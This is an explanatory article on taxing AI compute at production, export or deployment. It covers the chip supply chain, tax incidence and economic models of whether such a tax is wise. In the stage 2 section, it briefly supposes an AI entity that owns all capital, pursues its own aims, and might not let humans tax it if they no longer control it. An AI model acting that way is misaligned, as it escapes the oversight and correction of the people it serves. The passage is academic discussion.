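# Taxing AI compute at production, export or deployment

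## AI compute and the points where it could be taxed

A compute tax is a levy on AI chips or on the computing that companies do with them. "Compute" means both the computing work that trains and runs AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Economists and politicians, mostly in the United States, began to take the idea seriously in late 2025 and 2026, largely because they worried that AI would replace workers and reduce the wages on which most taxes fall. A government could charge the tax where factories make the chips, where the chips cross a border, or where they operate in data centres. This stage, called the point of levy, determines who must send the tax to the government, which country collects it and how easily a company can avoid it.

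### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and making or using one takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one operation on numbers with a fractional part.

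The chips are used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's numbers until it predicts the data well. In inference, the numbers stay fixed and the model answers requests. A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and providers bill by the token. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference already took most of the world's AI compute by early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

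The balance is different at the companies that build the leading models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference and half for research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a tax on final training runs alone would probably miss most of the compute even at a company whose business is training models.

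AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues explain why chips are the practical thing to tax, and most later proposals rely on their argument. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to trace, but officials can find and count chips because they are physical objects made by a few companies, housed by the thousand in large buildings, and draw a great deal of power.

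AI chips are commonly compared in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that most developers used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. These figures are based on specifications, and real performance can differ from them. That is tolerable in a research estimate but would be much more contentious in a tax bill.

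### From the lithography machine to the user

The supply chain for an Nvidia chip used for OpenAI's work begins in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. No other company makes these machines. ASML planned at least 60 standard EUV machines for 2026, 36% more than the year before, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing*.

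The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% (the figures are rounded). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung's third-quarter revenue from this memory was $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's was $7.6 billion, though Bernstein based the estimate on regional export statistics. Micron is American, but Samsung and SK Hynix are both South Korean, so which of them leads hardly matters to a tax collector.

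Nvidia, based in California, designs and sells AI chips but does not manufacture them. Its chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and Google's and Amazon's chips account for much of the rest. AMD, also American, and China's Huawei have smaller shares.

Foundries manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates the business. It had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 71% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%. A separate count by the market-research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), is within a percentage point of Counterpoint's for the same quarter. Both counts cover all foundry work, including chips for phones and cars, so neither measures TSMC's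 share of AI chips specifically. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory.

Next, a server assembler mounts the chip on a board, and the board in a rack with cooling, power supplies and network links. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, in factories in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. This step makes customs officers' work harder, because from here on the chip travels inside a larger and more expensive machine.

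The rack goes to a data centre, and the owner is probably a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centres on a very large scale. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These shares are by the owner's nationality, but a tax on data centres depends on where the chips are, and an American hyperscaler can put its chips in Ireland or Malaysia.

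OpenAI owns very little hardware. It rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, much as Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. By Epoch AI's median estimates, which have wide margins of error, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at probably under 4 million H100-equivalents, out of some 16 million in operation. A tax on every AI chip would therefore reach many businesses besides the makers of chatbots. The users are at the end of the chain, and OpenAI has around a billion of them.

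### Three places to charge the tax

| Point of levy | What sets off the tax | Who would file it | Which government could charge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | A chip leaves the factory, or its designer first sells it | The foundry (TSMC) or the designer (Nvidia) | Taiwan, where the factories stand, or the United States, where the designers are based |
| Export | A chip, or a server with chips in it, crosses a border | The exporter, or the importer if the buyer's country charges a tariff | The country the goods leave, or the one they enter |
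| Deployment | Chips operate in a data centre, or a customer buys what they produce | The data-centre operator, cloud provider or AI company | The town, state or country where the data centre stands; for sales of tokens, the customer's country too |

A tax at production is attractive because a government would deal with only a handful of taxpayers, but it is hard to decide who the producer is. TSMC makes the chip and Nvidia sells it, and they answer to different governments. The Netherlands could tax lithography machines and South Korea could tax memory, but an EUV machine also prints chips for phones, so the tax would spread well beyond AI. Google designs TPUs largely for its own data centres, and chips it doesn't sell have no sale price to tax. Epoch AI instead uses the estimated amount Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, but that kind of price is much lower than the one Nvidia charges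 its customers.

Existing customs services could collect an export levy. Export is also the only one of the three points where a national policy specifically targets AI chips, through the US charges on certain chips bound for China. However, an export levy misses every chip that stays in the country. This is a large gap for a country such as the United States, which designs most of the chips and whose companies own most of them.

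Deployment offers the most choice of what to tax. An operator could owe tax on its installed chips, electricity use or revenue, and an AI company could owe it on the tokens it sells. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts possible American taxes by who would pay them and by whether local, state or federal government could charge them. Ten of the 34 fall on data centres and two on chips, which is roughly what one would expect, since American lawmakers have far more data centres than chip factories within reach. Because developers rent their computing capacity, the company that files the tax will often be the one renting it out, and the developer will bear the tax through higher rent.

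### Some tax vocabulary

Suppose a government charges a 10% tax on every AI chip a company sells. The chips are the tax base, the thing the government measures and taxes. The tax is an excise, like the duties on petrol and cigarettes, because it applies to one kind of product. It is also an ad valorem tax, because it is a percentage of value. A fixed sum per chip would be a per-unit tax.

A percentage tax and a fixed tax per chip would each push buyers towards a different company's chips, for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Epoch AI lists an Nvidia H100 at $25,000 and a Google TPU v5p, which has slightly under half the H100's computing power, at about $6,000. A 10% tax would therefore come to $2,500 on the H100 and about $1,300 on the same amount of compute in TPUs. A fixed tax of $2,500 per chip would also come to $2,500 on the H100, but to more than $5,000 on the same compute in TPUs.

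The incidence of a tax is how its burden is divided, regardless of who sends the payment to the government. Suppose Nvidia pays a tax of $2,500 per chip and raises its price by $2,000. Pass-through, the share of the tax added to the price, is then 80%, and Nvidia bears the remaining $500. Microsoft, which buys the chips, can try to recover the extra $2,000 by charging OpenAI more to rent them, and OpenAI can try to recover it from its subscribers.

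Profit can be divided into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs to go ahead. If a fund can earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk, a new data centre has to be expected to earn about 8%. Anything above that is economic rent, such as the extra a chip designer earns because its customers have no good alternative. A tax that takes only rent leaves the investment worth making, but a tax that also cuts into the normal return will stop some investments.

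Developers can also avoid the tax by shifting their work from taxed chips in Virginia to untaxed ones in Malaysia, which is called leakage. One standard remedy is a border adjustment. The United States would charge the same tax on computing that Americans buy from Malaysia, and perhaps refund it on computing that American firms sell abroad.

### What the tax is supposed to achieve

People who want a compute tax want it for at least four different reasons, and they do not always say which.

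The simplest reason to tax compute is to raise revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali points out, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A company can buy a lot of compute while running at a loss for years, so a tax on compute would raise money from it long before a tax on profits did.

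Another reason to tax compute is to replace taxes on wages. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and the law taxes income from capital more lightly. If AI moves income from employees to shareholders, revenue could shrink while the economy grows. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, summarises projections by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that complicate this argument. In every scenario, AI makes the economy grow enough that federal debt after three decades is 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP lower than it would be without AI. The reduction is largest in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the rich. Mass displacement therefore need not leave the government with less money than it would have without AI. Displaced workers would still need help, but any tax could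 fund it. Even in the best scenario, debt still rises from 101% of GDP today to about 126% in 2056.

A third group wants AI companies to pay for harms, such as the strain that data centres put on local power and water supplies. A tax for this purpose has to vary with the damage. A levy per chip charges the same for a chip that runs on hydroelectric power as for one that runs on coal, so a charge on electricity, water or emissions would work better.

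The last aim is to slow or steer AI development. Sastry and colleagues include changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments could do through compute, though the co-authors disagree about which of their options would be wise. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, sees slower development as a reason not to tax AI. If you tax it, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", he told Roll Call for *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Someone who wants AI to slow down would welcome the first effect but worry that development would move elsewhere.

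These aims get in each other's way, above all the first and the last. Gordon and Patel put it this way: a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises real money probably does little to slow AI. Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Say buyers in a country would take 1 million AI chips a year without a tax, and every $1,000 of tax per chip puts them off buying 40,000. With a tax of $t$ dollars per chip, revenue is

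$$R = t\,(1{,}000{,}000 - 40t).$$

A tax of $2,500 per chip reduces sales by 10% and raises $2.25 billion. A tax of $22,500 per chip raises the same amount but reduces sales by 90%, so a finance minister would prefer the lower tax and a campaigner for slower AI the higher one.

By the same arithmetic, Gordon and Patel seem to overstate the conflict a little. Raising the tax anywhere between zero and $12,500 brings in more money and deters more buyers, so both camps can support a higher rate over that range. At $12,500, sales have halved and revenue peaks at $6.25 billion. Beyond that, deterring more sales reduces revenue. Where the peak lies for real AI chips depends on how readily buyers give up, switch or move abroad, and nobody has observed that at high tax rates.

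The designs also differ in what they deter. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on training compute discourages the work that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A token tax falls on useful and wasteful uses alike. In theory, a tax on windfall profits would deter nobody, but such profits are hard to tax and may be years away.

### From robots to compute

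The argument about lost wages predates chatbots. In 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots to recover the tax on pay that governments lose when machines take workers' jobs. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the compute tax back to that proposal, as do some supporters of the tax. A practical weakness of the robot tax was that robots are hard to define. "What counts as one robot?" the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Chips are easier to count because they are physical goods, but Holtz-Eakin thinks tokens are no easier to define than robots.

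The revival began among economists. In December 2025 Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that advanced robotics and AI would undermine the usual case against taxing capital, which is that machines make workers more productive and so raise their pay. Brian Albrecht, of the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that the usual case holds until robots have completely taken over, and later called a compute tax "a REALLY dumb idea", according to TaxProf Blog. In January 2026 Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) compared taxes on robots, computing power and tokens in *Future tax policy* and examined when each would make sense. In March Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argued in *Position* for token taxes in particular, partly on the ground that governments could enforce them with tools already proposed or in use for overseeing compute.

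By May the idea had reached the Wall Street Journal. Anton Korinek told the paper that half a year earlier people heard of it "only in very select circles", according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). In the same article, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo pointed out that a general tax on compute would also raise the cost of uses such as drug discovery and weather forecasting.

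Politicians soon followed with their own proposals. By late June, Roll Call reported, Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed an excise on the energy data centres use, and Representative Greg Casar a tax on tokens. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator in Michigan, wanted a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships. Senator Ron Wyden later proposed an excise on new data centres. All four are Democrats, and their taxes would all apply at deployment. Republicans in Congress have said little about AI taxes, according to Leddy in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, and not all of them share Rounds's view. Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" when asked about it.

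## Economic models of whether to tax compute

The standard economic case against a compute tax rests on a 1971 theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Roughly, a government that can tax whatever people buy should not tax what businesses buy from each other, and businesses buy nearly all AI compute. But the theorem depends on assumptions that AI makes less plausible, and several newer models that drop one or another of them reach a different conclusion.

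### Why economists dislike taxing a business input

A tax on compute can make a business switch to a less efficient method and raise no revenue. Suppose a tax preparer can complete a batch of household tax returns with $60 of compute or $70 of clerks' time, and so uses compute. A 25% tax on compute raises its cost to $75, so the preparer switches to clerks. The country then spends $70 worth of work on a job that used to take $60, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the households' bill would have raised money and left the preparer using the cheaper method.

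An economy is production-efficient when it cannot make more of one good without making less of another or using more labor or materials. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees) proved that the best available tax system generally keeps production efficient, even though it distorts what people buy.

The proof separates the prices consumers pay, $q$, from the prices producers receive, $p$. Taxes are the gap between them. Because the government can tax every good at any rate, it can choose the two sets of prices independently. People's welfare, $V(q)$, depends only on the prices they face, wages included, as long as no profits reach them. The government's problem is then

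$$\max_q V(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X(q) \in G,$$

where $X(q)$ is what people want to buy at those prices and $G$ is everything the economy is able to produce.

The best solution must lie at the limit of what the economy can make. If it left some work or materials going to waste, the government could slightly cut the consumer price of something households buy but do not sell, such as electricity, which Diamond and Mirrlees mention. The unused resources could meet the small change in demand. The cut would help people and hurt nobody, so the original solution could not have been the best.

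A tax on sales between businesses keeps the economy from reaching that limit, as it did with the tax preparer. Firms that make no profit have to pass the tax on in their prices, so a tax on the final good could raise the same money at the same final prices, without the waste.

*Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2026) uses a simple model to show that taxing an input such as compute lowers output. Upstream firms use labour to make the input, and downstream firms combine it with more labour to make the final good. An extra hour of labour upstream yields $G'$ units of the input, each of which adds $F_m$ to final output. An extra hour downstream adds $F_h$ directly. Output is highest when both hours add the same amount, $F_m G' = F_h$. But if buyers of the input pay $\tau_m$ times the seller's price, firms settle where $F_m G' = \tau_m F_h$. (The published note mistakenly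 puts the tax factor on the other side, which doesn't affect the result.) The two conditions match only when there is no tax ($\tau_m = 1$). With a 25% tax, the last hour spent making compute adds 25% more to output than the last hour spent downstream, so the country makes too little compute.

Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem relies on strong assumptions: the government can tax consumer purchases at any rate, firms take prices as given and earn no untaxed profits, and production does not harm consumers directly, as pollution does. None of these holds exactly for AI in the United States, where the federal government taxes consumption very little, Nvidia has considerable power over its prices, and data centres can push up their neighbours' electricity bills. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a compute tax, though this does not make one a good idea.

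In one version of Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's model, the upstream firms are profitable, but the government still leaves the input untaxed. Instead, it taxes consumption and subsidises wages by the same factor, so the subsidy offsets the tax for wage earners and the whole burden falls on profit income. In practice, this works only if the owners of the profitable firms spend their money in the country that charges the tax, and many of Nvidia's shareholders presumably do not.

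The case for taxing compute at the border depends on whether a country can affect world prices. By Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning, a country too small to do so should put no tariff on goods its businesses use, which would include imported AI chips. For a country with market power, they write, "If there is a monopoly position to be exploited, it should be." The United States or Taiwan might therefore gain by charging foreign buyers of AI chips. But this result counts only the exporting country's welfare, an attitude Diamond and Mirrlees say they do not recommend, and their analysis leaves out strategic contests between governments.

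### Stage 1: people are still the main consumers

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this tradition to a future in which machines can do essentially all economically valuable work. They divide the transition into two stages. In stage 1, labour's share of national income shrinks, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, AI systems produce most output and also use much of it for purposes that don't benefit people.

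Taxes on pay fail early. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people's willingness to work responds to after-tax pay. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a rise in capital's share from a third to 90% lowers this ceiling from 50% of output to under 10%. Labour-tax revenue could still grow in dollars if output grew fast enough, as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge.

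Korinek and Lockwood want consumption taxes to become the main source of tax revenue. For example, someone with $100 could spend it now or invest it at 5% and spend $105 next year. A permanent 25% consumption tax would reduce what the money buys to $80 worth of goods now or $84 worth next year, so waiting would still pay 5%. A 40% tax on investment income would leave $100 now or $103 next year, so waiting would pay only 3% and people would save less. The consumption tax also reaches the rich, because it has the same effect as taking 20% of all wages and 20% of the wealth people already own. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5% would raise enough to replace every tax the United States now collects.

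Compute is a form of capital, so in their scheme a compute tax has the faults of the tax on investment income. They allow capital taxes in stage 1 only as a second-best tool, for when evasion or administrative costs keep consumption taxes too low. A small capital tax is then worthwhile because the first dollars it moves from rich to poor do real good, and such a slight distortion of saving does almost no harm. This argument is for a tax on all capital. The case for taxing compute alone must be weaker, because that would also push businesses from chips towards other equipment.

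Korinek and Lockwood are more favourable to taxes on tokens and other AI services, provided that only final consumers pay them. Only a tax at deployment can meet this condition, because nobody can tell at production or export whether a chip will be used to answer a teenager's homework question or to help a company search for a new drug. The tax must also fall on what customers buy, since a tax on a data centre's chips or electricity would affect both consumer and business use.

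*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a shorter version for general readers, compares a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek has an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which would pay such a tax directly or through the price of renting compute, though the article says the company had no input. A more important limit on Korinek and Lockwood's verdict is that they consider taxes only as a way to raise revenue, leaving out AI's harms and the possibility of steering its development.

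### Stage 2: AI systems absorb the output

Consumption taxes fail too if AI systems keep most of what they make and reinvest it. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the economy's capital, $K_t$. Each dollar of capital becomes $A$ dollars by the end of the year, counting the original dollar. The entity spends some of this on its own aims, beyond the reach of any tax, and keeps a fraction $\gamma$. Under the preferences Korinek and Lockwood assume, that fraction does not depend on the tax. The government takes a share $\tau$ of what the entity keeps and gives it to people to consume, $c_t$:

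$$c_t = \tau\gamma A K_t, \qquad K_{t+1} = (1-\tau)\gamma A K_t.$$

They compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree. Taking more now leaves less to grow. People's lifetime welfare is the sum of $\beta^t \ln c_t$ over all future years, where $\beta$ is the weight they give next year's welfare relative to this year's. Since capital shrinks or grows by the same factor every year, consumption in year $t$ is

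$$c_t = \tau\gamma A K_0\,[(1-\tau)\gamma A]^t.$$

Taking logarithms and summing over all years, the part of welfare that depends on the tax is

$$\frac{\ln \tau}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta \ln(1-\tau)}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The left-hand term rises with the tax, because people get a bigger share each year, and the right-hand term falls with it, because capital grows more slowly. Welfare is highest where the gain and the loss from a slightly higher tax balance:

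$$\frac{1}{\tau(1-\beta)} = \frac{\beta}{(1-\tau)(1-\beta)^2}.$$

Cross-multiplying gives $(1-\tau)(1-\beta) = \beta\tau$, and so

$$\tau^* = 1-\beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.96$, a common value, the best tax rate is 4%. The rate depends only on how patient humans are, not on the AI's productivity or aims.

The 4% rate applies to both the stock of capital and its return, so the tax takes more than 4% of the year's gain. If $\gamma A$ is 1.2, $100 of capital becomes $120 and the tax takes $4.80, or 24% of the $20 gain. After the tax, capital still grows by about 15% a year.

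The result is so clean because of the logarithm. Korinek and Lockwood also give a version in which people are less willing to put off consumption. The measure of that willingness is the elasticity $\sigma$, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. Along the best path, consumption grows each year by a factor of $(\beta\gamma A)^\sigma$. Capital has to grow at the same pace, and it grows by $(1-\tau)\gamma A$. Setting the two equal gives

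$$\tau^* = 1 - \beta^{\sigma}(\gamma A)^{\sigma-1}.$$

For $\beta = 0.96$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\gamma A = 1.2$,

$$\tau^* = 1 - \sqrt{0.96}\,/\sqrt{1.2} \approx 1 - 0.894 \approx 0.106,$$

or about 11%. On the same $100, the tax is now about $12.70, roughly 63% of the gain, and capital grows by 7%. People who know that growth will make them rich later want more of the money now. A return factor of 1.5 would push the rate to 20%, so in this version the AI's productivity matters a great deal.

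The rate applies to everything the AI entity owns, including power plants and robots. An annual charge on installed chips would partly replicate this. A one-off tax when a chip leaves the factory would replicate it poorly, because it would miss whatever the entity accumulates afterwards.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that the scenario is coherent. If humans still control the AI, there is so much wealth that discouraging some investment hardly matters, and governments already know how to tax capital. If humans do not control it, it is unclear why the AI would let them tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not address this second problem, because it assumes that the entity pays. Weinzierl also offers a reason to tax capital that optimal-tax theory leaves out. People may not accept an economic system in which the owners of AI get hugely rich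 and pay little tax.

### The chip makers' excess profits

Korinek and Lockwood treat companies that make compute differently from companies that own it. In a footnote, they point out that if chip producers earn more than a normal return, for instance because of a monopoly, taxing the excess is an efficient way to raise money. This holds in both stages and does not depend on a forecast about AI.

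The footnote supports a tax on Nvidia's excess profits, which is different from an excise on its chips. A 30% tax on a monopolist's profit doesn't change which price earns it the most. A charge of $2,500 per chip makes every sale less profitable, so the company will usually raise its price and sell fewer chips. How much of an excise the chip maker absorbs depends on the market.

Excess profits are also hard to isolate. In theory, a cash-flow tax can do it by letting companies immediately deduct the full cost of their investments, but the government then has to pay companies that make losses. Some of what looks like monopoly profit is the reward for investing in a chip design that might have failed, and taxing that reward heavily will lead fewer companies to take such risks.

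Existing profit taxes may capture little of the surplus from automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the ordinary corporate tax reached almost none of the lasting surplus. The AI levy tested in the same simulation had a real efficiency cost once companies responded by using less AI. The simulation doesn't include energy or compute costs, so its levy represents AI taxes in general.

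### Models that favour slowing or steering AI

All of this assumes that a government can let the market choose the technology and then share out the proceeds. *Steering Technological Progress*, a set of slides by Korinek and Stiglitz (2022), confirms that if sharing cost nothing, a planner should pick the technology that produces the most. But sharing does have a cost, and when safety nets work badly, it can be better to discourage inventions that push wages down, even if that reduces output somewhat.

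One argument for taxing robots is that it steers technological progress in ways that protect wages, and Korinek and Lockwood think similar reasoning covers compute and tokens. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that steering becomes more valuable as technology starts to devalue labour, then less valuable past a critical point, because protecting wages does little good once work is worth almost nothing. Policy should then shift to redistribution. The steering case for a compute tax is therefore strongest early in the transition, when the case for using the tax to raise revenue is weakest.

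A compute tax is also poorly suited to steering innovation. In *Steering Technological Progress*, an innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour and if the workers it affects are relatively poor. A program that helps a nurse read scans and one that replaces the nurse could run on the same chip, and a compute tax would apply equally to both.

Whether AI should be taxed or subsidised can depend on which workers it replaces. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) recommends taxing traditional capital and subsidising AI. In its model, the government sees what people earn but not what they could earn, so a well-paid office worker can work less and collect support meant for manual workers. AI narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which reduces the incentive to do this and makes redistribution cheaper. This result depends on office workers still being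 paid more than manual workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites research in which it may become best to tax AI instead once office workers are paid less.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the strongest case for a tax on automation, and the case does not depend on caring about inequality. Laid-off workers spend less, so a company that automates reduces its competitors' sales as well as its own. It keeps all of the savings in wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

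Suppose a company saves $70 by using AI for $30 to do a task that it pays a worker $100 to do. Workers spend half their pay on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the pay they lose, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal companies, the one that automates loses $5 of those sales and its six rivals together lose $30. Each further task is harder to automate, so companies stop at some point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions in one of their illustrations. In it, every company automates 65% of its tasks because it would earn less by holding back alone, although all seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35%.

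The remedy is a tax equal to the harm each company does to the others. If $\ell$ is the industry's lost sales per automated task and $N$ the number of companies, the right tax is

$$\tau^* = \ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

or $30 per task in the example. A monopolist would owe nothing, because it has no rivals to hurt. A tax on profits would not help, since it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation and leaves the most profitable level unchanged. This is exactly what made a profit tax attractive for raising revenue. A universal basic income fails for a similar reason: it adds to everyone's sales whether or not they automate.

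A compute tax could work by making AI more expensive, but the rate would have to be very high. Suppose $30 of AI displaces a worker, the right tax is also $30, and compute is the whole cost of the AI. The tax rate would have to be 100%. If better chips cut the cost to $10, the right tax would still be $30, because the harm depends on the lost wage, and the rate would have to rise to 300%. The rate would have to keep rising as AI got cheaper. A compute tax would also fall on every use of AI that displaces nobody.

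The basic model probably overstates the problem, because it covers a single industry and assumes that company owners spend none of their extra profit there. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some of that money return as spending, the gap between actual and ideal automation narrows. The formula could also call for a subsidy instead of a tax if displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, because automation would then create customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a tax is more likely to be needed, since workers in past layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of pay. The size of the tax depends on how the pay of workers displaced by AI would change, and they have no estimate of that.

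A related argument supports a temporary tax. Nathan Zorzi and a co-author concluded that automation was moving too fast and should be slowed by half, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022). Displaced workers can be financially vulnerable while they retrain, and companies may not take that into account. A tax would slow adoption until those workers had moved to new jobs.

Harms outside the labour market give another reason to set Diamond and Mirrlees aside, since their proof assumes there are none. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, want taxes that make companies pay for damage, compensate the people who suffer it, and fund the regulators who oversee AI. A charge on the electricity a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while a charge on the capacity it reserves encourages it to forecast its needs accurately, so that other customers do not pay for power lines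 nobody uses. Faivre and Cen also think some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may not suit taxation.

### Supporters and critics

The best-known supporter is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, who told the Wall Street Journal that the idea was "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in a Cato Institute (2026) article critical of AI taxes). Johnson's aim is to slow automation, so the revenue models do not refute his argument. His argument does require something like the lost-customers model or the retraining model to be right, and compute to be a good enough stand-in for the automation taxed in those models. Greg Casar, the congressman who proposed a token tax, wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should both slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme.

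Other supporters base their case on the existing tax code. IPS Journal points out that about 85% of US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, while companies can write off AI investments on generous terms. It favours taxing chips, energy or compute time. The 85% figure slightly overstates the share that comes from taxes on work, since Korinek and Lockwood note that roughly a fifth of individual income tax comes from business and investment income.

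There is good evidence that the US tax code favours automation. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that moving from the US tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on capital and labour would raise employment by about 4%. But this is a reason to change how the code treats workers and machines in general, perhaps by cutting payroll taxes. A new tax on one kind of machine would correct only part of the bias and add another distortion.

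The economist Brian Albrecht argues against the tax in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), starting from Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem. He agrees that the tax code favours machines, but would fix that before creating a new tax. He is right that the theorem counts against taxing compute for revenue, but the comparison is with a broad consumption tax, which the US federal government does not have. The fair comparison may be with a higher corporate or payroll tax, and the theorem is much less useful there.

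Albrecht also argues that a compute tax would compound as it moves down the supply chain, and that workers would end up paying it through lower wages. The compounding seems overstated. If compute is 5% of a drug company's costs, a single 10% tax on compute raises the company's total costs by about 0.5%. The tax would compound only if the government charged it again at each resale.

His argument about wages is stronger. If investors can take their money elsewhere, they will accept nothing less than the normal return, and a tax that drives away equipment leaves workers less productive. However, this result applies to workers on average and over the long run. The tax could still raise the wages of the particular people whom AI replaces, which is what Korinek and Stiglitz care about. The argument also loses its force in stage 2, when hardly any wages are left to lower.

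Albrecht even raises the possibility of subsidising compute, since companies that use it learn things that benefit others. He does not argue strongly for a subsidy, because Nvidia may already capture most of that benefit and people can claim spillovers to justify almost any policy. The same caution should apply to arguments for taxing compute because of AI's harms.

ITIF, a think tank, objects that a compute tax would slow productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects this growth to average only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with over 3% in many years of the 1960s. ITIF is surely right that the tax would slow growth, but it doesn't estimate how much a given tax would slow it. It also expects investment to go abroad, which is a problem for any tax that only one country charges.

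ITIF's argument about the tax base is less convincing. It calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, and that the average annual decline over 73 years was about 0.1 points. A decline of 1 point a year for a decade would never reach that threshold, but it would leave the government with a much smaller part of national income when more people might need support. ITIF argues more convincingly that past declines in labour's share went mostly to housing and self-employment, not to machines. But this is evidence about earlier technology, while Korinek and Lockwood's stages concern machines that can do nearly everything.

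The two sides also count the threatened jobs differently. ITIF cites an estimate that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite an estimate that language models could affect some of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers. Both estimates could be true, and neither is a forecast of how many people will lose their jobs.

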